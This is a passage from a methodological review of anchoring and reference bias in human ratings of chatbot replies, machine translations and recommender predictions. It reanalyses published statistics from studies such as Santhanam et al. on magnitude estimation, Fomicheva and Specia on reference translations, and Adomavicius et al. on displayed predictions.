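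The paper describes such an approach, since its analyses use the "aggregated value" of each participant's responses for the whole task. Santhanam adds in the 2021 dissertation that the significance tests were two-way analyses of variance, which estimate the effects of the anchor and the layout together. The p-value limits how much the workers' averages can have differed, so we can check by arithmetic whether it fits this description.

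With separate screens, a difference of 7.77 between groups of 18 and 19 people reaches p < 0.001 only if the standard deviation of the workers' averages within each group is at most about 6.6. The published subgroup averages imply a standard deviation of 6.55 even if everyone within a subgroup had exactly the same average. In the anchor group, for instance, five people averaged 83 and the other 14 averaged 64. So if the p-value applies to this difference by itself, it almost certainly was not calculated from one average per worker.

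It may instead apply to the anchor's effect over both layouts. The standard deviation could then be as high as 14, and the subgroup averages require it to be at least 9.2. That range is narrow for a scale on which people may type any number. With a standard deviation of 25, the same effect would have a p-value of about 0.06.

The anchor's effect was 6.25 points larger on the joint screen than on separate screens, but this difference is not statistically significant. Even with the smallest standard deviation that the published averages allow, its p-value is about 0.14. The claim that separate screens weaken anchoring therefore has little support, with or without the five experienced workers.

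Santhanam and colleagues posted their anonymised data and analysis code on GitHub. An analyst could use them to repeat the test with one mean score per worker, and again with each worker's median, which a few extreme scores would hardly affect.

### A scale without a unit

The strongest alternative explanation to anchoring is that the two groups in effect used different scales. Santhanam and colleagues removed the reference but kept the open-ended scale, so workers without an anchor had to decide for themselves what a 60 or a 100 meant.

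A worker might think the human reply deserves 80 out of 100 and a chatbot's reply 60. Without a reference, the worker rates the chatbot's reply 60. With the human reply fixed at 100, the correct rating for the chatbot's reply is 60/80 × 100, or 75. The rating rises by 15 points without any bias, because the worker has only converted the same opinion to a different scale.

Given the published averages, this explanation would account for the whole difference on the joint screen if workers without an anchor had thought the human replies worth about 81 on average, because 58.92/0.81 is 72.7. For separate screens, the figure is 89. Both are believable scores for ordinary Reddit comments on a scale of 0 to 100, and averages near 60 suggest that many workers did use something like that scale. The researchers could have tested the explanation by asking the no-anchor workers to score the human reply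 as a fourth, unlabelled reply.

Some workers may have chosen a quite different range. If four of the seven slow workers on the joint screen averaged 65, and the other three marked out of ten and averaged 6, their combined average would be 39.7, almost exactly the published 39.65. This example is hypothetical, but anyone with the individual scores could check whether something similar happened. Experienced workers might be especially likely to reuse a scale from an earlier study.

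An anchor that only changes the unit workers use preserves the order of the replies and the ratios between their scores, but one that changes what workers notice may alter both. To distinguish these effects, an analyst could divide each worker's scores by that worker's average and check whether the anchor still changes the relative scores of Seq2Seq, HRED and THRED. The published results include averages for groups of workers but not for the three programs, so readers can't tell whether the anchor would have changed anyone's choice of the best program.

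The missing unit also makes it harder to separate the effect of the number from that of the text. A value of 100 can bias scores towards 100, but it can also give people a scale to use, which is not a bias. A group that sees the human reply without a number has no unit either, so its average could differ from the full anchor group's for this reason alone.

### Did the anchor make workers agree?

Santhanam and colleagues put the scores on a logarithmic scale and measured agreement with the ICC. They report that consistency was generally higher with an anchor. The first two columns of numbers are theirs. The last two are ICCs for a single worker, recalculated by assuming that the published values describe the average of everyone in the group.

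| | No anchor | Anchor | No anchor, one worker | Anchor, one worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint screen, readability | 0.74 | 0.921 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Joint screen, coherence | 0.76 | 0.855 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Separate screens, readability | 0.874 | 0.835 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Separate screens, coherence | 0.151 | 0.727 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

The anchor raised agreement in three of the four rows but lowered it for readability on separate screens. Workers there already agreed well without any reference, and better than workers without one on the joint screen. People can evidently share a standard of readability without seeing a model reply or a number, perhaps because the instructions defined readability in concrete terms such as grammar and repeated words.

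The assumption about averaging fits the data closely. If 18 workers reach an ICC of 0.74, a random five of them should reach 0.44 and the other 13 should reach 0.67. The paper reports exactly these values for readability ratings on the joint screen without an anchor, with 0.44 for the five experienced workers and 0.67 for the 13 inexperienced ones. The difference therefore reflects the number of workers, not their experience, although Santhanam and colleagues conclude that inexperienced workers tend to be more consistent.

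Some differences are far too large for group size to explain. For example, the ICC for readability on separate screens with the anchor was 0.93 among 13 inexperienced workers and −0.2 among six experienced ones. The results for time are also mixed. Faster workers agreed slightly more in the only comparison between equal groups, which had 11 workers each and used the joint screen with an anchor. Their ICC was 0.86 for readability and 0.785 for coherence, against 0.83 and 0.68 for the slower workers. For readability on separate screens with the anchor, the published ICC was higher for the 14 faster workers (0.726) than for the five slower ones (0.556), but the per-worker value was lower (0.16 against 0.20).

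The low value of 0.151 affects the overall picture most. It means that the 18 workers who judged coherence on its own screen, without a reference, hardly agreed. The paper marks it as significant at p < 0.001, like every other value in the table. But if it is a consistency ICC for 150 replies, the usual test gives a p-value of about 0.07, and the ICC would have to be about 0.3 or more to reach p < 0.001.

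Santhanam and colleagues attribute the low value to coherence being subjective and therefore hard to agree on without an anchor. But subjectivity alone should also have lowered agreement on the joint screen, where workers without an anchor reached 0.76 for coherence. Their agreement on readability was slightly lower, at 0.74, which is an exception to the paper's statement that readability was the more consistent quality in both layouts.

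One possible reason for the difference is that raters on the joint screen let their readability scores guide their coherence scores, so their agreement about grammar carried over to coherence. With separate screens, raters would have to judge relevance by itself. A human reply could help them by showing what a relevant answer looks like, but a bare 100 would help little, so the rise from 0.151 to 0.727 would be due to the text. If this explanation is right, readability and coherence scores should correlate more strongly on the joint screen, which the public data could confirm or rule out.

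A few unusual workers could also have produced the low value. On a logarithmic scale, very small numbers have a very large effect. The distance from 1 to 100 is between six and seven times that from 50 to 100, and because the ICC uses squared distances, it counts about 44 times as much. One person who types 1 for every irrelevant reply can therefore outweigh many who stay between 50 and 100. The subgroup values hint at something like this, since the ICC for coherence was 0.46 among the 11 inexperienced workers in this group and −0.88 among the seven experienced ones. (A negative estimate means that the average scores of the replies differed less than the noise in the ratings would lead one to expect.)

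Personal units explain less about agreement than about average ratings. On a logarithmic scale, each worker's unit is a constant offset, which does not affect the consistency form of the ICC. The paper does not specify which form it uses. If it uses the consistency form, workers must have either changed their units during the task or been affected by the anchor in some other way when making their judgements.

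The human replies could have raised the ICC without making anyone a more careful judge of the chatbots, because their quality varied while their value stayed at 100. Chatbot replies should have looked better next to a careless reply from the person on Reddit and worse next to a thoughtful one. All the anchored workers saw the same human replies, so their scores would have risen and fallen together from one conversation to the next. This would increase the differences between replies that workers have in common, which raises the ICC. The number alone could not have had this effect, because it was the same in every conversation.

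Santhanam and colleagues recommend magnitude estimation for future studies, partly because of the agreement they found and partly because 42 of the 77 workers said they preferred it to a Likert scale. A 42 to 35 split could easily occur by chance. No group in this experiment used a Likert scale, so the results cannot show which method gives more agreement.

### The follow-up that did not appear

Santhanam and colleagues list as a limitation that they were "unable to determine" whether the numerical or the textual anchor caused the effect. They were planning an extension with additional conditions to separate the two. The smallest version would add one group that sees only the human reply and another that sees only a number. They also call the study exploratory and intend to preregister later ones, which would fix the analysis before the data are collected. Preregistration would have been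 useful here because the researchers compared four groups by quality, time and two kinds of experience.

The extension does not appear in the group's later accounts. Santhanam and colleagues presented a short version of the experiment at a 2020 workshop on evaluating computer-written text and described only the same four groups. Santhanam's 2021 dissertation reports the experiment with the same 77 workers and the same averages. Its evaluation chapter ends with plans to study anchoring and confirmation bias in more depth and to test continuous scales with no reference value, even though the no-anchor groups had already used such a scale. The dissertation contains no experiment that varies the number and the text separately.

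No later publication of the follow-up is known. The computer science bibliography dblp lists none on its *Sashank Santhanam* page as of August 2024, and the most recent entry there is a 2023 paper about recognising names in text. Karduni or Shaikh could have published one without Santhanam, which that page would not list. Later work by others on displayed scores includes *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), where the judges are AI models rather than crowd workers.

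## A text without a number: model answers and added context

The 2019 comparison of fixed and computed references kept the human reply the same and changed the number beside it. Machine translation researchers had already run the reverse experiment, showing judges a human text with no score and varying only its wording between groups. The wording probably affects the judges' scores, although researchers disagree about how much. In dialogue experiments, researchers also found that the same text can help workers answer one question and mislead them on another.

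### The same translations with four references

People who rate machine translations often can't read the original language, so they compare the machine's version with a human one, the reference translation. Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, tested whether the choice of reference translation changes the scores. They used Chinese news sentences that four professional teams had each translated into English. The teams' translations differed a great deal, with an average similarity of 0.33 on a scale of shared words and word order where 1 means identical.

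Twenty volunteers, all native English speakers and either professional translators or language researchers, scored the same 100 machine translations. They worked in four groups of five, and each group compared the machine translations with human translations by a different team. They rated how much of the human translation's meaning the machine translation expressed, from 1 (None) to 5 (All). Five more people, who knew Chinese, compared the machine translations with the Chinese originals instead.

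The volunteers saw no score for the reference and all rated the same machine translations, so any difference between the groups must come from the reference text or from the people themselves. This isolates the text, which the 2020 experiment could not do. But every group had a reference, so the design measures the effect of swapping one reference text for another, not the effect of showing one at all.

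The table gives each group's average score, the BLEU score of the machine translations against the same reference, and the group's average score for one example sentence.

| | Reference 1 | Reference 2 | Reference 3 | Reference 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' average | 1.98 | 2.34 | 2.56 | 2.74 |
| BLEU | 0.165 | 0.137 | 0.168 | 0.106 |
| Example sentence | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

The judges' averages don't follow BLEU, though they should if judges simply rewarded shared wording. Reference 4 has the least overlap with the machine translations but the highest average, while Reference 1 has nearly the most overlap and the lowest average.

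Wording seems to matter more in the example. The machine wrote "But all this is beyond the control of you." Reference 1 is almost the same, "But all this is beyond your control." Reference 3 is "However, not everything is up to you to decide." The group with Reference 1 was the strictest overall, yet it gave the machine's sentence 1.4 points more than its average. The other groups' scores for the sentence were within 0.6 points of their averages.

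Fomicheva and Specia think judges in such cases unfairly penalize a correct translation for differing from the reference. However, Reference 3 allows that some things may be up to you, while the machine translation does not. A judge who gives the machine translation a 2 may be correctly answering the question on the screen. The researcher makes the mistake later, by treating that score as a measure of faithfulness to the Chinese.

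The size of the effect may also be unusual, because Fomicheva and Specia chose the 100 sentences, out of 919, for which the machine translations' similarity to the four references varied most.

### A dispute about agreement

Fomicheva and Specia based their conclusion mainly on agreement between pairs of judges. They measured it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

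| Kappa | Different references | Same reference | Chinese original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0.163 | 0.197 | 0.190 |
| Partial credit for close scores | 0.330 | 0.373 | 0.336 |
| Ignoring differences of one step | 0.597 | 0.662 | 0.643 |

Judges with the same reference agreed slightly more than judges with different references, and Fomicheva and Specia reported the difference as statistically significant. Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017), in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, found several errors in the published code that made the confidence intervals too narrow. The corrected intervals overlap, and Ma and colleagues concluded that the experiment provides no evidence of reference bias. But overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, and an experiment with 20 judges could easily miss a modest one.

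Ma and colleagues also discounted the gap of 0.76 points between the highest and lowest group averages. They argued that personal differences alone might explain it, because individual judges who shared a reference had averages up to 0.97 points apart. But the average of five people should vary much less than that of one person. The ranges within the four groups were 0.55, 0.66, 0.91 and 0.97. By a rough calculation, personal differences of that size would put the highest and lowest averages of four random groups about 0.3 points apart, and a gap of 0.76 or more would occur only once or twice in a hundred experiments. The averages are better evidence of an effect than the kappas if the researchers assigned judges to groups at random, which their paper does not mention.

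If some groups were stricter than others, that would lower kappa across references, just as it lowers the agreement form of the ICC. So the kappas do not show that a new reference changes which translations judges prefer.

### Ratings compared with corrections

To find out whether a reference misleads people, researchers need a measure of quality that doesn't depend on it. Ma and colleagues had professional translators correct each machine translation using the original text but not the reference. The corrected version should differ from the machine's only where the machine made a mistake. Crowd workers on Mechanical Turk then rated the machine translations from 0 to 100, in one run against an ordinary reference and in another against the corrected version. Each translation received at least 15 ratings per run.

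If raters give undeserved credit for similar wording, some translations should score well against the reference and badly against the corrected version. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.885 for Fomicheva and Specia's 100 translations and at 0.854 for 70 translations from English to Spanish, so this rarely happened. BLEU's correlations with the ratings against corrected versions were only 0.399 and 0.588, which suggests that differences in wording affected people's ratings far less than they affected BLEU scores.

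Two translations stood out because they scored low against the reference and high against the corrected version. In one case the reference contained an error. In the other, the machine translated "A straightforward man" as "a simple man" and the human translated it as "a sincere man". Both are acceptable, but they mean different things. Ma and colleagues considered two cases too few to show a general bias, but they are still clear examples of a reference misleading people. In both, the reference differed from the machine translation in meaning as well as wording, which is rare in translation but normal in conversation.

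The test also cannot detect whether a reference made every worker stricter. Its correlations use scores that Ma and colleagues standardised for each worker, which removes differences in overall level.

A larger study did find reference bias. *Machine Translation Human Evaluation* (Bentivogli, Cettolo and colleagues, 2018) analysed nine programs' translations of 603 sentences from TED talks, from Dutch to German and from Romanian to Italian. Bilingual linguists had rated the translations against the original and against a human reference, and professional translators had corrected them. Ratings against the original matched the amount of correction considerably better than ratings against the reference did.

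Bentivogli and colleagues also counted the edits needed to turn each machine translation into the reference. This count correlated much better with the reference-based ratings than with the source-based ones, which suggests that linguists who saw the reference were partly rating distance from it. Much of that distance is not error, since the Dutch–German translations needed edits to about 66% of their words to match the reference but only 30% to match their own corrected versions.

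The two studies' results contradict each other less than their conclusions do. A correlation of 0.885 leaves about a fifth of the variation between translations unexplained, and that fifth could include a modest bias as well as ordinary noise.

Even a modest bias could matter when two competitors are close. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) discusses a 2019 competition in which raters compared the output of a German–English program and that of a second human translator with the same reference translation. The program's output was closer to the reference on an automatic similarity score (35.9, against 21.9 for the translator). Raters may therefore have marked the translator down for differing from the reference, which would weaken the claim that the program had matched human quality.

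### When the model answer is not the best answer

A reference can also mislead workers because it is worse than the text they are rating. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, examined expert error annotations from the main annual machine translation competition. Human references ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three pairs in 2024. Between 19% and 87% of reference segments contained at least one annotated error, depending on the language pair. Kim and colleagues tested how such errors affect automatic metrics, not people, but a worker who treats a flawed reference as the standard may well mistake an improvement for a fault.

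The problem also occurs outside translation. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), annotators rated human-written reference outputs lower overall than the outputs of all four models. Workers who see a 100 beside a human reply and take it to mean full marks may therefore overrate that reply.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* also shows that a list of errors can act as a textual anchor, as a model answer can. Some annotators checked each output for a list of errors before giving an overall score, while others gave only the overall score. Overall scores correlated more strongly with the listed errors in the group that had checked for them. Such a list may remind people of faults they would have missed or make them overlook faults that are not on it, and either effect could explain the stronger correlation.

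### How much of the conversation workers see

Chatbot raters, unlike translation raters, can usually read the original, because it is the conversation itself. In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) varied how much of the conversation raters saw. The 40 conversations came from a collection in which one person, standing in for a chatbot, recommends films to another. Seventy-eight Mechanical Turk workers judged whether a reply was relevant to the request (yes or no) and how useful it was (on three levels). Three workers judged each quality of each reply in each of six conditions. Those judging usefulness always saw the user's next message as well.

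The table shows agreement between workers, again as kappa.

| Text added to the current exchange | Relevance | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Three earlier messages | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Seven earlier messages | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| The user's original request | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| The request in GPT-4's words | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4's summary of the conversation | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Workers rated more replies as relevant and useful when they saw no earlier messages. Siro and colleagues suggest that people give a reply the benefit of the doubt when they have no evidence against it. Added text lowered ratings here, whereas the combined anchor used in 2020 raised them. The effect of a text depends on what workers learn from it, so a text does not pull scores in a fixed direction as a high number might.

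The earlier messages almost certainly informed the workers' relevance ratings, since nobody can tell whether a film fits a request they haven't seen. The most helpful addition was also the simplest, a message in the user's own words that a program found by searching for phrases such as "looking for". When GPT-4 restated the request, workers agreed no better than with no context, and on usefulness they agreed less. With only 40 replies, differences of about 0.1 could be chance, but GPT-4's wording may also have confused workers. One of its summaries describes a user who wants a thrilling crime film like *Thor: Ragnarok*, which is a superhero comedy. A worker who reads only the summary can't tell whether the user or GPT-4 mixed up the genres.

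The usefulness ratings are harder to interpret. Siro and colleagues compared the majority label for each reply when workers saw no context and when they saw seven earlier messages, and the two labels matched for only 14.63% of replies. If context made no difference, even labels assigned at random on the three-level scale should match at least a third of the time. Unless the figure is a mistake, the extra messages changed the labels systematically.

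But within each of these conditions, workers agreed fairly well, with kappas of 0.64 and 0.56. If every reply has one correct label, then for more than 40% of the replies, at least one of the two sets must be wrong. Agreement can't show which one. Ratings from the people who took part in the conversations would be the natural way to decide, but Siro and colleagues acknowledge that they have none.

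### The user's next message

In a related experiment, the same researchers tested how seeing the user's reaction to a reply affects workers' ratings (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2024, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems*). They had 84 workers rate 100 film recommendations on a slider from 0 to 100. One version showed the request and the recommendation, and the other added the user's next message, for example that they had already seen the film. The slider started at 0 in both versions, so only the text differed. Two experts separately rated how satisfied the user would be.

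In each cell of the table, the figure without the next message comes first and the figure with it second.

| | Median rating | ICC | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 71 → 65 | 0.84 → 0.74 | 0.56 → 0.51 |
| Usefulness | 70 → 56 | 0.76 → 0.74 | 0.55 → 0.66 |
| Interestingness | 37 → 50 | 0.55 → 0.47 | 0.31 → 0.39 |
| Explanation quality | 25 → 22 | 0.51 → 0.54 | 0.44 → 0.42 |

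Workers rated usefulness much like relevance when they couldn't see the user's next message. When they could, their usefulness ratings fell and came closer to the experts'. One would expect this if the message informed them, because it might reveal that the user had already seen a suggested film, which would make the suggestion relevant but not useful.

The same message seems to have misled some workers about relevance, which depends only on the request. They gave high scores to recommendations that the user accepted but that did not fit the request, and low scores to recommendations that fit the request when the user disliked the film for another reason. The average relevance score did not change significantly, so these errors may have partly cancelled out.

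The experts are an imperfect standard. Siro and colleagues write that they collected the expert ratings "using the same setup". If the experts also read the next message, their usefulness ratings may match the workers' better because both groups reacted to the same text. Ratings from the users would avoid this problem.

Siro and colleagues also conclude that the next message improves agreement when a request is unclear, although the ICC fell for three of the four qualities. They split the replies into halves with high and low disagreement, and counted how many moved from the high half to the low half when the message was included. For usefulness, 22 of the roughly 50 replies in the high half moved, and for the other qualities between 18 and 25 did. But about 25 would move by chance if disagreement without the message were unrelated to disagreement with it. If the researchers split each version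 at its own median, just as many replies must also have moved from the low half to the high half. The counts are therefore no evidence of better agreement, even if the message did clarify some individual requests.

### Tests with a known correct answer

Recent studies have examined how references affect automatic scores and AI judges. *Same Output, Different Gold* (2026) scored one annotator's unchanged work against two sets of reference answers and got 91.62 and 86.67. These scores were calculated, so rater bias can't explain the difference. A score that measures closeness to a reference will change when the reference does, which may explain some of the differences between Fomicheva and Specia's groups.

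Researchers can use questions with known answers to test whether seeing a model answer helps or harms ratings. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), AI judges rate known-correct and known-wrong answers with and without the correct answer in view. Researchers could run the same test with crowd workers. If the correct answer informs workers, they should lower their ratings of wrong answers but not of correct answers in different words. If they lower both, they are rating similarity to the answer shown. The test would work for factual questions, but much less well for open-ended ones, such as what to do tonight.

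## A number without a text: displayed scores and the rater's previous score

To isolate the effect of a number, researchers need a task in which people see a score but no model answer. Recommender systems, which suggest films or products, provide one. They often predict how much a person will like something and later collect that person's own rating. In several experiments, researchers made up predictions or raised or lowered the system's own, and people's ratings moved towards the numbers they saw. Each score a crowd worker types may also influence the next one.

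### A made-up rating for a television episode

*Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2011) describes three laboratory experiments that became the basis of a journal article, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013). In one experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known situation comedy and rated it from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. Most of them saw a message giving a recommender system's predicted rating for them, either 1.5 or 4.5. The researchers had assigned these numbers at random, so they contained no information about the episode or the viewer's taste.

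Some people saw the message before the episode and others saw it afterwards, just before rating. Two more groups saw it beforehand with a warning that the system was "in its early stages of development" and its prediction only tentative. The table gives the average ratings. People who saw no prediction gave an average rating of 3.22.

| | Prediction of 4.5 | Prediction of 1.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
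| Before the episode | 3.48 | 2.78 | 0.70 |
| After the episode | 3.43 | 2.88 | 0.55 |
| Before the episode, with a warning | 3.08 | 2.83 | 0.25 |

The number caused each gap, because the words around it stayed the same. It had about the same effect after the episode as before it, so it didn't need to change how people experienced the programme. It probably affected them when they were choosing a rating.

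The warning reverses this test by changing the words while the number stays the same. The gap was clearly significant without the warning but not with it. Adomavicius and colleagues concluded that people consider the source's reliability, and that anchoring is therefore not purely numerical. But they did not test whether the two gaps differed. The published averages and standard deviations give a difference of 0.45 between the gaps, with a standard error of about 0.35 and a p-value of about 0.2. The effect size they report for the groups with the warning, 0.16 standard deviations, also looks too small, since the same figures give 0.27. The warning may well have weakened the anchoring effect, but the experiment is too small to establish that.

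Nearly all the change came from people who saw the high prediction. Their average fell by 0.40 with the warning, while the average after a low prediction rose by only 0.05. People may discount praise from an unreliable source more readily than criticism, but with about 30 people in each group, the difference could also be due to chance.

### How far ratings move

In the second experiment, a working recommender system predicted how 197 people would rate programmes they had not seen. The researchers showed some people the real prediction, some a prediction raised or lowered by 1.5 points, and some no prediction. Ratings averaged 0.40 points above the real prediction when people saw a raised one and 0.12 points below it when they saw a lowered one. The 3-point difference between the raised and lowered predictions therefore moved ratings by 0.52 points, or 0.17 per point. The corresponding figure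 for the made-up predictions, shown before the episode without a warning, is 0.23.

The effect was larger in the third experiment, where 61 people rated jokes. Each person saw some real predictions and others that had been shifted up or down by as much as 1.5 points. Ratings moved by 0.35 points for every point of shift, roughly linearly over the whole range. A later review by the same researchers, *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (2022), gives 0.35 as the usual size of the effect, although both television experiments found smaller effects. Crowd workers who type hundreds of scores for short replies may be more like the joke raters than like people who have just watched television for 20 minutes.

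People also varied widely in how closely they followed the number. The correlation between the change in the prediction and the change in the rating averaged 0.37, but for individual joke raters it ranged from −0.27 to 0.87.

In the television experiment, showing people the real prediction hardly changed the average rating, which was 0.13 points above the prediction when they saw it and 0.14 above when they did not. The predictions may still have influenced people. If each person moved a third of the way towards a prediction that was right on average, some ratings would rise, others would fall, and the mean would stay about the same. The ratings would lie closer to the predictions, making the system look more accurate than it is. Comparing averages can therefore miss the effect of an anchor that is close to what people would have said anyway.

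The size of this effect doesn't transfer directly to magnitude estimation. The displayed rating was a prediction for the same programme or joke that people were about to rate, and they could ignore it. In magnitude estimation, the 100 is the score given to a different reply, and workers have to use it as a reference. A worker who gives a chatbot's reply 60 after seeing a human reply scored at 100 has therefore not necessarily resisted an anchor.

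### Digits, stars and bars

If numbers are especially strong anchors, showing the same prediction in another form should weaken the anchoring effect. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Recommender System Biases*, tested this with seven displays and another set of ratings of jokes. They raised or lowered some of a real system's predictions by one star. The table shows how much higher people's ratings were after a raised prediction than after a lowered one, with the real prediction subtracted from each rating.

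| Display | Gap between raised and lowered predictions |
|---|---|
| Precise number | 0.80 |
| Vague number | 0.77 |
| Stars only | 0.67 |
| Stars with a number | 0.60 |
| Precise graphic | 0.49 |
| Vague graphic | 0.48 |
| Binary | 0.45 |

Every display produced a clear effect. Among the four plain numeric and graphic displays, using numbers instead of graphics widened the gap by a statistically significant 0.27, while precision made almost no difference. These results do not support Bockstedt's statement, in Emory Business's *Online ratings systems shouldn't just be a numbers game* (2020), that making the numbers less specific also reduced the bias.

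Showing a number with the stars influenced people's ratings slightly less than showing stars alone, though the difference was no larger than chance could explain. This may be because people gave their own ratings in stars, so the displayed stars were already in the form of their answer and the number added little.

A second experiment in the same study tested this idea by varying both what people saw and how they answered. The gaps for the four combinations are below.

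| | Answer on a graphic scale | Answer with a number |
|---|---|---|
| Graphic prediction | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Numeric prediction | 0.55 | 0.79 |

Whether people answered with a number or on a graphic scale, the prediction shown in the same format had the stronger pull. Matching the two formats increased the gap by 0.22, while numeric display by itself added 0.06, with a standard error of 0.11. In the review, Adomavicius and colleagues call the evidence for the effect of matching consistent and the evidence for a special effect of numbers partial. Much of the apparent effect of digits in the seven-display experiment may therefore come from the answer format. In magnitude estimation, the formats match completely, since workers see a number and type a number on the same scale.

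A displayed score can also affect answers given on a different scale. In another experiment that the review describes, people saw predicted ratings in stars and then stated how many cents they would pay for a song. An extra star raised the price they offered by almost 20%. They couldn't have copied the number, because the two scales had different units and ranges, so they must have taken it as a sign of how good the song was supposed to be.

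Changing the format while keeping the message the same can show whether digits add something to that message, but not what would happen without any quantity. A bar that is nine-tenths full still shows roughly how high the prediction is, and people can easily turn it back into a number. The gap of about 0.5 that remained with graphic displays is therefore not the effect of a text. The displays also didn't all convey quite the same message, because a binary display leaves out how much the system predicts someone will like the joke.

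The review also covers recommendations shown without a score. When recommender systems listed the items they considered best for a user and included predicted ratings, people's own ratings shifted in the usual way. When the lists only identified the items as top recommendations, Adomavicius and colleagues found no discernible effect. This suggests that praise without a number is a weak anchor. But a label such as "top recommendation" gives far less information than a model answer, which shows the rater what a good reply looks like. The result is therefore weak evidence about how a human reply without a score would affect chatbot ratings.

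### When one rating predicts the next

Raters who see no displayed score still have a recent number in mind, the one they gave to the previous item. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for its influence in existing data from crowd workers. They used a regression of this form:

rating = β0 + β1 × previous rating + β2 × quality of the current item + noise

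The measure of quality is usually an expert's judgement. If workers consider each item separately, β1 should be zero, because the previous rating would not help predict the current one once the equation includes the item's quality.

Suppose two workers rate the same chatbot reply. The first has just rated a different reply 90, and the second has just rated one 30. If β1, the coefficient on the previous rating, is 0.1, the regression predicts that the first worker will rate the shared reply 6 points higher than the second. This is a pull towards the previous rating, as in anchoring. If β1 is −0.1, the regression predicts that the first worker will rate it 6 points lower. A negative coefficient may reflect contrast, where a good reply makes the next one look worse, or the gambler's fallacy, the belief that after several answers of one kind the other kind is due.

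Mathur and colleagues found both signs. The groups in the last column differ because the original datasets did.

| Task | β1, good workers | β1, comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | −0.169 | −0.102 (all workers) |
| Which of two events came first? | −0.567 | 0.198 (all workers) |
| How strong are the emotions in a headline? | −0.01 | −0.04 (less accurate workers) |
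| How much of the meaning does a translation keep? | 0.030 | 0.192 (rejected workers) |

The coefficients for good workers are statistically significant except in the headline task. The 0.198 is probably a misprint, because the text describes this coefficient as negative.

The first two tasks have only two possible answers, so their coefficients are in log odds and do not translate into points. In the order-of-events task, the coefficient of −0.567 means that a worker with a 50% chance of choosing an answer after giving the opposite one has only a 36% chance after giving the same one. The effect is large, and the gambler's fallacy is a natural explanation when people expect a balanced mix of two answers.

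The translation task is closest to rating chatbot replies, since workers judged quality on a slider from 0 to 100. The coefficient of 0.030 is small and means that a previous score 50 points higher raises the next by 1.5 points. The influence also faded with practice, from 0.044 in the first third of a batch of 100 translations to 0.015 in the last, though not among rejected workers. Mathur and colleagues suggest that workers need time to settle on how to use the scale.

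The result for headlines does not rule out carry-over between neighbouring scores. Workers rated each headline for six emotions and for how positive or negative it was, but Mathur and colleagues compared each score only with the previous score for the same quality, with six other ratings in between. A worker's score for anger could have influenced the score for disgust a few seconds later without affecting this test. In chatbot studies, the number a worker types for a reply's readability could likewise influence the number they type for its coherence.

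### What the regression leaves out

The small coefficient for translations may understate the carry-over. Mathur and colleagues had no expert scores for this task, so they measured each translation's quality by the average score from at least 15 good workers, all of whom saw the translations in the same order. If a bad translation lowers everyone's score for the next one, it also lowers the next one's average, and the regression then treats the shared error as a difference in quality.

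In a simpler comparison, which does include the shared error, translations that followed a high-scoring one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a low-scoring one. Chance differences in quality between neighbouring translations may account for part of this gap. Still, Mathur and colleagues thought a gap this large could change the ranking of translation programs if one program's output regularly followed good or bad translations.

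A positive β1 could also arise because workers' standards drift, even if the previous score influenced no one. Someone who becomes stricter halfway through a batch will give low scores to several translations in a row, even without remembering any of the earlier scores. The researchers adjusted for each worker's overall level, but this does not remove changes within a batch. Displayed predictions provide stronger evidence of cause and effect because a researcher can assign them at random, which is impossible with a worker's honest rating of the previous item.

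### The previous text and the previous score

The previous item leaves the worker with two possible anchors, a text and a score. A worker who has just scored a nonsensical reply 20 may type a low number next because 20 is still in mind. The same worker may instead be more generous, because almost any reply looks good after nonsense. These opposite effects can cancel out, so β1 may be near zero even when both are present.

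One way to separate the effect of a rater's previous score from that of the previous item is to add the previous item's quality to the regression, as Huang, He and colleagues (2018) did in *Sequential biases on subjective judgments*. In their first experiment, 25 students rated the attractiveness of faces from 1 to 8. Another group had already rated the faces, so each face had a value that did not depend on the students' answers. The students' ratings moved towards their previous rating (standardised coefficient 0.21) and away from the previous face's value (−0.11).

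Separating the effect of the previous stimulus from that of the previous answer can change the sign of a coefficient. Twenty-two people estimated how many coins had flashed up on a screen in Morimoto and Makioka's *Serial dependence in estimates of the monetary value of coins* (2022). When the regression left out their previous answers, the previous number of coins seemed to attract the next estimate, with a coefficient of 0.053. When it included those answers, the coefficient was −0.089 for the coins and 0.179 for the answers. The coins had appeared to attract the next estimate because their number was correlated with the previous answers.

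Gallagher and Benton (2024), in *Characterizing serial dependence as an attraction to prior response*, separated the effect of the previous answer from that of the previous image. Participants judged the orientation of images, and the researchers chose each new orientation to lie between that of the previous image and the participant's previous answer. Attraction to the image and attraction to the answer would therefore shift the new judgement in opposite directions. The new judgements shifted towards the previous answer and away from the previous image.

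Another approach is to change the question between items. Huang and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment by Pegors and colleagues in which people alternately rated how dark a person's hair was and how attractive a person was. A high rating for hair darkness raised the next rating for attractiveness, although it carried no information about attractiveness. The effect disappeared when people alternated between rating faces and rating the temperature of places. But Huang and colleagues found that even ratings of very different items, ringtones and faces, pulled each other.

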